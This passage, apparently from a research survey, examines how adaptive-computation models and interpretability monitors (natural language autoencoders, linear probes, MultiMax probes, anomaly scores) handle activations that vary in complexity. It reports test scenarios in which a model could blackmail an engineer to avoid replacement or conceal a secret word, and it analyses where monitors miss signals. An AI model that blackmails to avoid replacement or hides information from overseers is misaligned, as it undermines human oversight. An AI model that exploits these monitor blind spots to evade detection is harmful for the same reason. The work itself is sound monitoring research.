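In natural language, the link with difficulty disappeared. Moosa and colleagues added both kinds of decision to a looped Llama model and tested it on school mathematics problems with zero, one or two extra clauses. With two extra clauses, the early version's accuracy fell from 45.7 to 5.8 per cent, but its average depth went from 6.06 passes to 5.98. The stepwise version's average depth went from 4.11 to 4.00. These figures average over all the tokens in an answer, which Curth and colleagues criticise.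 Extra clauses may add steps to a solution without making a typical token harder.

Some tokens can also benefit more than others from a similar amount of computation. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) sorted tokens into ten equal groups by their surprisal before the first of six repeated steps. Over those steps, surprisal fell by about 0.7 bits in the easiest group and 7.2 in the hardest. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a token that starts at 0.7 bits can't improve by more than that. A gate controls how much each step writes, and its value was only weakly correlated with difficulty (−0.07 to −0.04, where a negative value means more writing at harder tokens).

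### Can a router read the need from the activation?

A learned router can beat random skipping without using any information about individual tokens, if it learns which layers the model can most easily do without. Glavas, Chataoui and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Dynamic layer selection in decoder-only transformers*, using OPT-1.3B, a 24-layer model. They gave every layer a small linear controller that took the token's activation as input and determined whether to run the layer. They then trained the same controllers with a constant input (a vector of ones), so the controllers could learn only how often to skip each layer. The controllers that received the activations did no better.

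A second experiment, on whole responses, was more promising. Glavas and colleagues generated each response with the full model and with versions that ran only 12, 8 or 4 layers. An oracle that knew the scores in advance then picked one version per prompt. It matched the full model's average score using an average of 5.6 layers, although the 4-layer version scored much lower on its own (0.249 against 0.342). But with four attempts to choose from, the oracle could pick a version that scored well by chance. Even with no limit on layers, it chose a shortened version for more than 68 per cent of the prompts. Since the full model is better on average, many of these choices probably reflect chance differences in the score rather than easy prompts.

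Later studies partly confirm the result for single tokens. Logan trained a linear router to tell from one activation whether the top prediction would still change. It needed an average of 7.99 passes to match the quality of running eight for every token, so it saved almost nothing. An untrained rule that stopped each token once its output had nearly stopped changing needed only 4.94. Logan's test program still ran every pass, so the rule lowered the average depth but not the computation done in the test. Similarly, *Don't Skip the Baseline* (2026) found that in mixture-of-experts models, no method of dynamically skipping experts consistently beat using a smaller fixed number of experts for every token.

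GateSkip's tests with a frozen language model give less support than they seem to for Laitenberger and colleagues' suggestion that ordinary activations may not reveal everything a router needs. With 15 per cent less computation, the model scored 12.7 on written answers when only the gates were trained and 23.2 when the whole model was trained. But the scores without any skipping were already 14.9 and 26.8, so skipping reduced accuracy by about the same share in both cases. Most of the gap must come from how the gates change the model's outputs.

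A looped model's activations can be used to decide when to stop computing, if training prepares them for it. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, 2026) trained looped models on modular arithmetic with a loss that scored the prediction after every pass and gave each pass a fixed weight. They then froze the models and trained new exit gates on the activations. These gates came close to the accuracy of the final pass while using far fewer passes on average. When an exit gate had been trained together with the model, fitting a new one afterwards did not help. Simple confidence rules did at least as well as learned gates, reaching 99 per cent accuracy with about 1.5 passes on average.

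The finding of Glavas and colleagues applies to simple controllers that read activations from a model whose intermediate layers never had to produce predictions. The activations may still contain information about how much processing a token needs. A linear reader of a single activation may get very little usable information, while a reader that compares successive predictions gets more.

### Hard calculations with short answers

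Even if computation tracked difficulty perfectly, difficulty need not track the amount of information. Working out whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones takes more steps for a longer string, but the answer is always one bit. Popescu and colleagues tested looped models on strings of up to 40 bits and found that they settled later on longer ones. But a longer string also contains more information, so length changes both the content of the text and the work required.

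Another of ANIRA's tasks separates the two better. The input lists up to 50 nodes in a ring, each with an arrow to the next, in scrambled order. The model must name the node that lies $K$ steps after a given one. Depth at the answer rose with $K$, which ran up to 4, although the ring stayed the same and the answer was always one node out of 50, or 5.6 bits. Someone solving the task step by step would need to remember only the current node and the number of steps left, about 8 bits. The task therefore shows that more computation can be needed without more information being needed. It does not prove that the vector holds little, because the model may keep more than 8 bits in its activations, for example several candidates at once.

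The opposite case is a long list that a model only has to keep, which takes no further work once the list is in the residual stream. *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers* (2026) trained small models to copy or sort sequences. The router stopped computation as early as it could when copying, and later when sorting. Sorting needs more computation even though it leaves less information. A copy of ten random digits has to preserve all 33 bits, while a sorted list of them is one of only 92,378 possibilities, which takes at most 16.5 bits.

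### The beginning-of-sequence token

The beginning-of-sequence token would seem to hold a great deal of information judging by computation, although it holds very little by feature count. GateSkip gives it the highest gate values, from the early layers onward, and it activates very few features in the BatchTopK autoencoder of Bussmann and colleagues. These measurements come from different language models, but in both models the token's activation is the same for every text.

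Laitenberger and colleagues argue that the high gate values are evidence against the token being redundant, because the gates would have given a redundant token low values. This assumes that a vector can matter only through the information it holds, but a constant can matter too. According to *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), models direct much of their attention to a few tokens with extremely large activations, including the first, and these tokens add a nearly constant term to attention's output. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) likewise describes the first token as a bias. Skipping the layer that produces such a constant could disrupt the processing of every later token, even though the constant holds no information about the text.

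In Qwen3-4B, a single layer makes most of the change to the first token's vector (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*). The model has no beginning-of-sequence token, so the first token can be any word, and different first words start with different embeddings. At layer 7, the feed-forward network makes the first token's vector hundreds of times longer. After that, the vector has nearly the same length and direction whatever the input, and later layers barely change it. By the injectivity theorem, vectors for different words almost surely still differ, but a description that allows a small relative error could leave out the difference. So the layer that changes this token's vector the most also removes most of what a reader could easily learn from it.

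### Finished and unfinished operators

ANIRA's arithmetic task offers a rough way to compare the effects of work and content. The expressions put each operator before its operands, so "+ × 2 3 − 5 1" means (2 × 3) + (5 − 1). Moosa and colleagues fitted a formula to the number of passes that the early version used on each token of the question. It explains about 63 per cent of the variation, and for this expression it gives:

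| Token | + | × | 2 | 3 | − | 5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

The minus sign gets the most because it comes just after the model has enough information to work out 2 × 3. For an operator in this position, the formula is

$$4.09 + 0.625\,s + 0.26\,d,$$

where $s$ is the number of operators in the part just completed and $d$ the number still waiting for operands. At the minus sign, both are 1.

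The arithmetic is modulo 23, so the result of the completed part is a single number from 0 to 22, and a larger $s$ means more work but no more information in that result. But the model still needs each waiting operator to find the answer. Completed and waiting operators both raise the number of passes, and a completed one adds more than twice as much. At the digits, the formula doesn't depend on the number of waiting operators, although the model still needs them. It may not have to store them in the digit's own vector, since attention can fetch them from earlier positions.

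Adaptive computation therefore supports the claim that tokens differ in how much processing they need. It is only indirect evidence about content, because a token can take more passes either when the model has more to keep track of or when a long calculation has a short result. A direct comparison would measure the depth at which each token settles and the description length of its activation at a fixed error, using the same model and text.

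## Monitors with a fixed budget

Applying the same effort to every activation limits some tools more than others, depending on their purpose. A tool that describes whole activations can't fit everything in when an activation holds the most information. A probe returns a single number no matter how much information the activation holds, but information it isn't meant to measure can distort that number.

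### Describing an activation in words

The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, turns an activation into a short text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives the activation in place of a token's embedding, inside a fixed prompt, and writes an explanation of it. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one the activation came from, reads the explanation and computes a vector from it. Training minimises the average squared distance between this vector and the original:

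$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathrm{AV}(h)}\left[\,\|h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2\,\right],$$

where $h$ is the activation, scaled to length 1, $z$ is the explanation, and AV and AR are the verbalizer and the reconstructor.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. Gradients can't pass through the verbalizer's choice of words, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It generates several explanations of the same activation, and training makes those with a lower error more likely. This objective doesn't reward readable text, and the explanations in some early runs became garbled while their scores improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text before each activation. Variance explained was 0.3 to 0.4 after this step, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and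 0.8.

Each explanation must be under 500 tokens. The texts behind the training activations are longer than that, so the verbalizer can't copy them out. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports that the verbalizers Anthropic released for open models write only about 130 tokens per activation. If prose carries 3 bits per token, 500 tokens hold 1,500 bits, which is enough to specify about 88 active features from a dictionary of 16,384, with 8 bits per weight. 130 tokens hold 390 bits, which is enough for about 20 features. The comparison is rough, because one phrase such as "legal text" may stand for many features.

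Since training scales all activations to the same length, a few very long vectors can't dominate the score as they can for sparse autoencoders. But variance explained is an average, so it can hide large errors on rare activations. Suppose all features are equally strong and at right angles to each other, and an explanation has room for 80. It can fully describe an activation with 20 features, but it misses four fifths of the squared length of one with 400. If one activation in a hundred has 400 features and the rest have 20, the average variance explained is still about 0.99. So we can't tell from the published averages whether rare, dense activations are described less completely than others. Plotting each activation's error against its number of active features would be a more direct test.

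A high score also doesn't show that an explanation is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an NLA that was initially trained to make implausible claims and still reached a variance explained of 0.68, against 0.70 for the standard version. The paper also discusses a similar verbalizer by Chalnev, whose explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, although linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Identifying one candidate among 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information, so an explanation can pass this test while leaving out nearly everything in the activation.

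Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations often contain false claims about the text, and that their rate stayed about the same during training. General claims about a text's subject were more reliable than names and quotations. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so repetition is a useful check, but it takes several explanations to check one finding.

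An explanation of limited length may have to leave out one detail to include another. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) followed NLAs for Qwen3-8B through 500 training steps. Scores on all their tests rose steeply during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became less likely to mention a plausible method behind a mathematical answer or to reveal when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training replaced this information with details that reduce the reconstruction error more. The information an auditor most wants may account for very little of a vector's squared length.

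Some information is also easier to find at another layer. Bazzani and Mossing tested models trained to keep a secret word. For six of the words, the standard NLA revealed the secret more often from an early layer's activation than from layer 24's, although it had trained on layer 24. A version that reads 28 layers at once did better on these models. If the information is hard to read at one layer, a longer explanation of a single activation from that layer would not have the same effect.

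### Choosing which tokens to explain

Writing hundreds of tokens about each activation is slow. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. An auditor therefore has a second budget, the number of activations they can explain.

Their test of evaluation awareness shows how this can go wrong. It checked whether explanations reveal that Claude Opus 4.6 suspects a test when it doesn't say so. They obtained explanations for 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, and counted the transcript as aware if a grader found a reference to being tested in any of the 50. More than 5 per cent of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Of 50 ordinary coding sessions, 2 (4 per cent) counted as aware, and both were about designing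 evaluations.

In a scenario where the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, however, the explanations showed awareness of being tested less often than the model's own words did. The model's remark about being tested takes up only a small part of a response of several thousand tokens, so a random sample can easily miss it. If one explanation in a hundred reveals awareness, sampling 50 random tokens would detect it in 39 per cent of transcripts. The figure falls to 5 per cent if only one explanation in a thousand does.

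But sampling can't be the whole reason, because even the explanations of tokens right next to the remark showed no sign of the suspicion. Either the verbalizer left it out, or the vectors at that layer didn't contain it in a form the verbalizer could use. In either case, explaining more tokens of the same kind would help little.

Torrielli and colleagues looked for a better way to choose which tokens to explain. They explained every token in four collections of transcripts, 4.7 million explanations in all, and had another model judge whether each explanation mentioned the threat under audit, such as an instruction hidden in a document or a word the model was concealing. They counted a position as useful if its explanation mentioned the threat, then tested whether measurements that take little compute could predict the useful positions. They scored each measurement by the probability that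 it ranks a useful position above a useless one, where guessing would score 0.5.

Surprisal and entropy poorly predicted which positions would yield useful explanations. Surprisal scored between 0.49 and 0.63 across 14 combinations of model and collection. Useful explanations came at low-entropy positions when the threat was a planted instruction, which is fluent and easy to predict, but at high-entropy positions when the model was concealing a word. Measures of the activation itself, such as how far it differs from the previous token's, did better but never exceeded 0.80. In 12 of the 14 combinations, the best predictor was a simple model given only a token's place in the conversation, such as whether it was in the user's message or in the markers just before the reply.

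With this predictor, explaining 5 per cent of the positions in three of the four collections achieved at least 95.8 per cent of the success rate of explaining all of them. Success meant finding at least one relevant explanation. In the fourth collection, which contains lies told by the audited model, the figure was 81 per cent. When Torrielli and colleagues required three relevant explanations, the figures for two of the first three collections fell to 79 and 57 per cent. The transcripts were also short, with median lengths of 74 to 264 tokens.

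Ranking positions by how strongly a few coordinates dominate the vector often put the wrong token first. On three of the four models with concealed words, the top position in every transcript was a token with an extremely large activation, such as the first token, and its explanation never mentioned the concealed word. These results measure how relevant the positions are to one audit, which is different from how much they contain. But they show that an auditor can't assume that surprising tokens or long vectors are the ones worth explaining.

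### Putting a price on length

An NLA can also learn how much to write about each activation. In 2026, a researcher trained several NLAs for Qwen3-8B, reducing the verbalizer's reward by a small penalty for every token it wrote. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, explanations became 28 per cent shorter and variance explained barely changed, rising by 0.007. With a penalty of 0.002, explanations became about 40 per cent shorter and variance explained fell by 0.015.

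Much of a normal explanation is therefore unnecessary for reconstruction. Some of the reduction in length came from terser wording, and it is unclear how much came from leaving information out. At the highest length penalty, 0.03 per token, the explanations mostly repeated the last few words of the input, and a few were empty. These words help reconstruct the vector, but an auditor already has them.

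The loss of 0.015 is again an average. Every activation may have lost about that much. Or, if variance explained was around 0.7 before, one activation in fifty may have lost everything its explanation had recovered while the others lost nothing, which would lower the average by about the same amount. The second case would be far worse for a monitor, particularly if those activations were the complicated ones.

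A commenter on the experiment argued against grading all explanations at a fixed length, since some activations need longer descriptions than others to reach the same error. Forcing a complicated activation into 16 tokens might also train the verbalizer to write unnaturally compressed text. With a penalty on length instead, the verbalizer can write more whenever the improvement outweighs the penalty.

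A length penalty doesn't guarantee that activations with more content get longer explanations, however. Suppose the reward is minus the squared error of a vector of length 1, with a penalty of 0.002 per token, and naming a feature takes ten tokens, for a total penalty of 0.02. If the activation has 20 equally strong features at right angles, each accounts for a twentieth of the squared length, so naming one reduces the error by 0.05, which is more than the penalty. If it has 400, naming one reduces the error by only 0.0025. The verbalizer would then describe all 20 features of the simpler activation and none of the 400, unless it found phrases that cover many features at once. Explanation length alone would therefore be a poor measure of content. As with feature counts, comparing lengths at a fixed error would be a better test.

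### Noise on a single readout

A linear probe for an activation of width 4,096 multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. The probe stays the same size however many features the activation represents, because it measures only one of them. But if features share dimensions, as in superposition, the other features still affect the probe's output.

Suppose an activation is a sum of $k$ features, each of strength 1, and a probe tests for one further feature by projecting the activation onto that feature's direction. If the feature is present, it adds 1 to the reading. Every other active feature adds its overlap with the probe's direction. For random directions in $d$ dimensions, these overlaps average zero and have a variance of $1/d$. The variances of $k$ independent overlaps add up to $k/d$, so the noise on the reading is about

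$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}.$$

With $d = 4{,}096$ and an alarm threshold of 0.5, halfway between absent and present, this gives:

| Other active features | Noise | False alarms, one probe | Typical largest reading among 65,536 absent features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07 | less than one in a trillion | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.07 per cent | 0.7 |
| 400 | 0.31 | 5.5 per cent | 1.3 |

The same probe, with the same threshold and number of operations, is almost perfect on sparse activations and unreliable on dense ones. At 400 active features, it also misses the feature in about 5.5 per cent of the cases where it is present. The last column matters when monitoring many properties at once. A present feature gives a clearly higher reading than all the absent ones when 20 features are active, but when 400 are active, some absent feature will usually give a higher reading than a present one.

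Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, work out the exact distribution for a similar case. They assume that the feature directions are random, every set of $k$ features is equally likely, and each feature is either on or off. Readings of absent features then follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{kH/d}$, where $H$ is a random number that all readings of one activation share. At a width of 4,096, $H$ rarely differs from 1 by more than a few per cent, so the simple estimate is very close.

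*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) proves that the width needed to read many features at once grows no faster than $k \log m$, where $m$ is the number of possible features. This bound holds with high probability for any given set of active features. A guarantee that covers all sets at once requires quadratic growth.

In real activations, features have different strengths, so the noise depends on the sum of their squared strengths rather than on their number. One feature of strength 20 causes as much noise as 400 of strength 1. The noise is roughly the length of the rest of the activation divided by $\sqrt d$, so a long vector can disturb a probe even if it contains few features. Scaling all vectors to the same length doesn't solve the problem for dense vectors, because it shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor.

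Features also tend to occur together. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), interference behaves like unstructured noise when features are sparse and weakly correlated, but correlated features can reinforce each other. If a probe for weapons overlaps with features for explosives and ammunition, these features will usually push the probe's reading in the right direction, but the explosives feature could also cause a false alarm on a text about quarrying.

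Training changes the probe's direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) splits the reading of a linear probe into three terms:

$$v\cdot h = \underbrace{(v\cdot w_i)\,f_i}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j\neq i}(v\cdot w_j)\,f_j}_{\text{cross-talk}} + \underbrace{v\cdot\xi}_{\text{residual}},$$

where $v$ is the probe's direction, $w_i$ the direction of the feature it looks for, $f_i$ that feature's strength, and $\xi$ whatever part of the activation $h$ the features don't account for. The estimate above assumes that $v$ equals $w_i$. A trained probe can tilt away from features that often interfere. If the target feature has an overlap of 0.3 with one common feature, turning the probe until that overlap is zero lowers the signal only from 1 to 0.95.

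A probe can't avoid all interference this way. If all features were equally common and far outnumbered the dimensions, interference would be about equally strong in every direction, and no other direction would be much better than the feature's own. Training the probe therefore helps most against features that are frequent in the training data. A probe trained mostly on sparse activations has had little chance to learn which features interfere in rare, dense ones. The estimates of 0.07 and 0.31 are best used as a guide to how errors grow with the number of features, and actual error rates need to be measured on dense activations.

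Active features can also cancel completely, and then no monitor can recover them. In an example from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a two-dimensional space. When all three are equally active, they add up to the zero vector, the same vector as when none is active.

### Extra computation for doubtful cases

Some monitors do vary their effort. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extend a linear probe with terms that respond to combinations of coordinates. Their truncated polynomial classifier computes

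$$P_n(z) = w_0 + w\cdot z + \sum_{k=2}^{n}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\lambda_r^{[k]}\left(u_r^{[k]}\cdot z\right)^k,$$

where $z$ is the activation averaged over all the tokens of a prompt. The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. Squaring a projection multiplies coordinates with each other, so the next term can respond when two coordinates are high together. Oldfield and colleagues use terms up to the fifth order and 64 projections for each order above the first. They train one order at a time and leave the earlier ones fixed, so the classifier also works if it stops early.

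To classify a prompt, the program does the following:

1. It computes the linear probe's score and converts it into a probability that the prompt is harmful.
2. If the probability is at most $\tau$ or at least $1-\tau$, it stops and returns the verdict.
3. Otherwise it adds the term of the next order to the score and returns to step 2, unless no terms are left.

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.2. A prompt with a linear score of 3 has a probability of 0.95, so the program stops at once. A prompt with a score of 0.4 has a probability of 0.60, so the program adds another term. If that term is −2, the score becomes −1.6 and the probability falls to 0.17. The program then returns "harmless".

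Oldfield and colleagues tested this on harmful and harmless prompts with four language models. The figures are F1 scores, which combine false alarms and misses into one number, with 100 as a perfect result:

| Language model | Linear probe | All five orders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.0 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.7 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.2 | 84.5 |

The polynomial came out ahead on all four models, but the gains are small for a test set of about 1,700 prompts. For suitable values of $\tau$, stopping early often did about as well as using all five orders, and on average used only slightly more parameters than the linear probe. Most prompts therefore didn't need the higher terms. Adding terms did not always improve the results.

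The stopping rule depends on how uncertain one verdict is, which is somewhat related to how much an activation contains. In the earlier unit-strength model, suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the monitor looks more closely at every reading between 0.3 and 0.7. With 20 other active features, almost no activations without the target feature get a closer look. With 400 other active features, about 16 per cent do. But another 1.3 per cent have readings above 0.7, so the monitor confidently raises false alarms on them without looking more closely. A dense activation can also be far from the threshold because the monitor is right to dismiss it. For example, a long proof in number theory may activate many features, but a weapons monitor can still dismiss it immediately.

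Averaging over tokens weakens the connection further. If one activation in a 200-token prompt is unusually dense, it makes up only half a per cent of the classifier's averaged input. We can therefore infer little about any single token from the number of terms.

### Finding a short signal in a long text

Averaging causes a more direct problem when only a few tokens carry the signal. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's probes for detecting requests to help with cyberattacks. The long prompts used to test these probes average more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code. A 90-token request makes up about one ten-thousandth of such a prompt, so it hardly changes an average over all tokens.

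Their MultiMax probe replaces the average with a maximum. A small network first transforms each activation into a vector $y_j$. Each of several heads, with its own learned direction $v_h$, then keeps only its highest score in the text:

$$f = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{j}\,\left(v_h\cdot y_j\right).$$

The version they chose for further tests takes weighted averages within every window of ten tokens and then keeps the highest. It trains only on short prompts. The error rates show what each design gains and loses, in per cent:

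| Probe | Missed requests, short prompts | Missed requests, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Same, trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Highest ten-token window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| MultiMax | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 9.5 | 0.0 | 82.1 |

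Averaging the token scores misses almost every harmful request in a long prompt, while taking the maximum finds nearly all of them. Training on long prompts also works, but it made training 22 times as expensive. MultiMax has many more false alarms than the window design, and the version with 20 heads flags most harmless prompts. The longer the text, the more likely it is that some harmless token gets a high score.

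The interference estimate suggests that dense activations could contribute heavily to these false alarms. In a 900,000-token text where every activation has 20 unit-strength features, the highest reading of an absent feature would typically be about 0.33. If one activation in a hundred has 400 features instead, the highest reading among those 9,000 activations would be about 1.15, above the value of 1 that the real feature gives, so the densest 1 per cent of the text would determine the verdict. This calculation treats tokens as independent, which neighbouring tokens are not, and Kramár and colleagues did not measure density. Averaging within a short window should reduce this noise if it varies from token to token, which may partly explain why the window design does better.

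Averaging can help when a signal spans many tokens. Bazzani and Mossing also gave NLAs the average of several neighbouring activations, to cover long transcripts with fewer explanations. The more activations they averaged, the less often the explanations revealed a secret word, which is easiest to read at the start of the reply. But when the model had made up facts over a longer passage, averaging made the explanations more likely to mention the fabrication, until the window became longer than the passage. A signal present at every token keeps its strength in the average, while details specific to each token partly cancel. The best window length therefore depends on how many tokens the signal spans, which an auditor may not know beforehand.

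Kramár and colleagues also pass doubtful prompts, those the probe scores between two thresholds, to a full language model. They use the probe's classification for the rest. Sending about 8 per cent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or the language model alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model.

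These monitors look for where a signal is strongest, or use more compute when a verdict is uncertain. Neither approach requires estimating how much information an activation contains. For example, a plainly worded request can produce a high score at a token with few active features, while a token that summarises pages of harmless code can score low. Penalizing explanation length comes closer to adapting to content, because what the verbalizer writes depends on how much of the whole vector it can still recover.

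### Probes at layers that some tokens skip

A probe normally reads vectors that have all gone through the same layers, but this changes if the language model itself varies its computation from token to token. With early exit, a token may have no activation at the probe's layer. With mixture-of-depths, a token that skips the layer keeps its old vector. Other designs substitute an approximation, as *SafeDepth* does in a 32-layer Llama model where tokens can skip any layer.

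When a token skips a layer, SafeDepth computes its next vector with a small network called an adapter:

$$\tilde h = h + W_{\mathrm{up}}\,\sigma\!\left(W_{\mathrm{down}}\,\mathrm{LN}(h)\right),$$

where LN is the usual rescaling step and $\sigma$ a nonlinear function. $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ compresses the vector into a much shorter one, and $W_{\mathrm{up}}$ expands the result to full width. In its initial training, the adapter learns to imitate the full layer's output, both in its distance from that output and in its direction. As in FlexiDepth, the token still computes its attention keys and values.

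The adapter's only input is the token's own vector. If the full layer would have used attention to copy information from an earlier token, the adapter can at best approximate it. Suppose one layer normally copies the plural subject from "keys" to "cabinet". If "cabinet" skips this layer, a probe for plural subjects can use only what the vector at "cabinet" already contained, plus any approximation the adapter adds. The adapter can also change the vector only along the limited set of directions that $W_{\mathrm{up}}$ provides. A probe trained on full-layer outputs may therefore give different readings for full-layer and adapter outputs, even when the token is the same.

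Without the adapters, the language model's score on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K fell from 66.6 to 4.0 per cent. The later layers evidently could not make good use of unadjusted vectors, and a probe trained on ordinary vectors might have similar trouble. The experiment tested only the model's answers, not a probe.

*SafeDepth* also tests probes, but in a way that avoids this difficulty. The researchers trained a separate linear probe at each layer to recognise harmful requests from the activation at the last token of the prompt. At layer 16, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 94.6 per cent of the time. The surrounding experiments used FlexiDepth, in which tokens can skip only layers 17 to 32, so every token has gone through the same layers at layer 16. The result therefore doesn't show how accurate a probe would be on a mixture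 of full and substituted outputs.

A probe may also correctly detect a harmful request without predicting whether the model will refuse it. Of 200 harmful requests, the probe at layer 20 flagged 62 that the model still answered harmfully. In seven further comparisons, changing whether a single later layer processed the prompt reversed the outcome, although harmful intent was already detectable. In another 170 cases, the model still refused after such a change. A probe placed before the optional layers has no access to the later computation that helps determine whether the model refuses.

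Developers who need to monitor a layer that tokens can skip could train the probe on vectors from both the tokens that skip the layer and the tokens it processes, then measure the probe's errors separately for each group. A single error rate could hide a problem with the tokens that skip, especially if there are few of them. The probe may also need a different threshold for each group, which is easy to apply because the router's decisions identify which tokens skipped the layer.

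## Spotting unusually complex states

A probe can detect only the property it was trained to detect. To catch problems nobody foresaw, a monitor could instead flag unusual internal states, such as activations that represent far more information than normal. But a state can be complex, unusual or concerning without being either of the other two.

A state is complex if it represents a lot, unusual if similar states are rare in some reference data, and concerning if it bears on safety. At the end of a long but routine contract, a model's state may be complex because it represents dozens of clauses, but the reference data may contain thousands of such contracts, and nothing in this one is dangerous. A Swahili remark about the weather is unusual if the reference data is all in English, but it is simple and harmless. A short reply that encourages a user to stop taking their medicine is concerning,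 although its states may represent little and it may use the same flattering phrases as many harmless replies.

### The number of active features

The most direct signal of complexity is the active-feature count,

$$L_0(x) = \#\{i : f_i(x) > 0\}.$$

According to *At the Edge of Understanding*, unfamiliar inputs are likely to need many active features, leave a large reconstruction error, or both, if the autoencoder approximates the model's states well. The paper proposes flagging such inputs before the model begins its reply. But if the dictionary has no features for an input, the error can be high while the count of active features is low, because few scores may pass the threshold. An ordinary token can also have a high count because of the autoencoder's dictionary or its rule for switching features off.

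Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested a score called L0 on models that sometimes answer by a faulty rule. Their TopK autoencoder activates the same number of features for every token, so a plain count of them would not vary. The score counts only the active features that were never active in trusted data, so it measures unusualness rather than complexity. On Llama 3.1 8B, its average AUROC was 0.737. AUROC is the probability that an anomalous case scores higher than a normal one, and guessing gives 0.5. Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how far a vector lies from normal ones, reached 0.741 without an autoencoder. The two scores' results had a correlation of 0.99 across datasets and layers.

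### The error a sparse autoencoder leaves

Reconstruction error measures what the active features fail to capture. Relative to the activation's length, it is

$$e(x) = \frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\|x\|^2}.$$

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this unexplained part, which they call dark matter, in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They ran 300 texts of 1,024 tokens through Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and fitted a linear formula that uses the activation to predict the squared length of the error. On new activations, the formula explained roughly 70 to 95 per cent of the variation in most layers. The token's identity, the vector's length, the number of active features and the model's prediction error were all much worse predictors, though token identity did better in the first few layers.

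Large autoencoders also had high reconstruction error on mostly the same tokens as small ones. The error therefore reflects a stable difference between tokens, although part of that difference may arise because autoencoders trained on the same text tend to lack the same rare features.

Reconstruction error can add only a limited amount to a linear probe, because the linear formula already predicts most of the variation in the error from the same activation the probe reads. The error could still help if the probe has too few labelled examples to find the right direction by itself.

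Even a simple state, such as an activation with a single strong feature, has a large error if the dictionary lacks that feature. A larger dictionary wouldn't remove all of the error, either. Engels and colleagues could predict about half of the error vector linearly from the activation. As dictionaries grew, with the average number of active features held fixed, the part they couldn't predict stayed about the same size in the middle layers. They suspect that this part consists mostly of something other than features the autoencoder hasn't learned yet.

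The size of the error is also a poor guide to its effect on the model. In 2024, a researcher replaced activations in GPT-2 Small with either their reconstructions or random vectors equally far from the original. The reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did. Many reconstructions had about the same effect as a random vector, but others had a far larger effect.

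Engels and colleagues summarise follow-up experiments in which the gap disappears if the comparison vector differs from the original along the direction between two real activations. Random directions may have little effect on the model. A monitor could measure the effect of the error directly, as the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ between the model's predictions with the original activation ($P$) and with its reconstruction ($Q$). This requires running the later layers a second time, and the divergence can miss information that the model uses only for later tokens.

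### Local intrinsic dimension

A local estimate of intrinsic dimension uses one activation's distances $Q_1 \le \dots \le Q_T$ to the $T$ nearest vectors in a reference set:

$$m(x) = \frac{T-1}{\sum_{j<T}\,(\log Q_T-\log Q_j)}.$$

Three neighbours at distances 2, 3 and 4 give a dimension of 2.0, while three at 3.5, 3.8 and 4 give 10.8, because in high dimensions most neighbours are almost equally far away.

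Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, used this to detect false answers. They expected false answers to have a higher dimension because they mix a human-written prompt with text that is less like natural language. For each of four question-answering datasets, they generated 2,000 answers with Llama 2 and read the activation at the last token in a middle layer. The figures are average AUROC for answers without worked examples in the prompt:

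| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Local dimension, corrected for uneven density | 0.746 | 0.764 |
| Local dimension, formula above | 0.737 | 0.751 |
| Entropy over the meanings of ten sampled answers | 0.694 | 0.736 |
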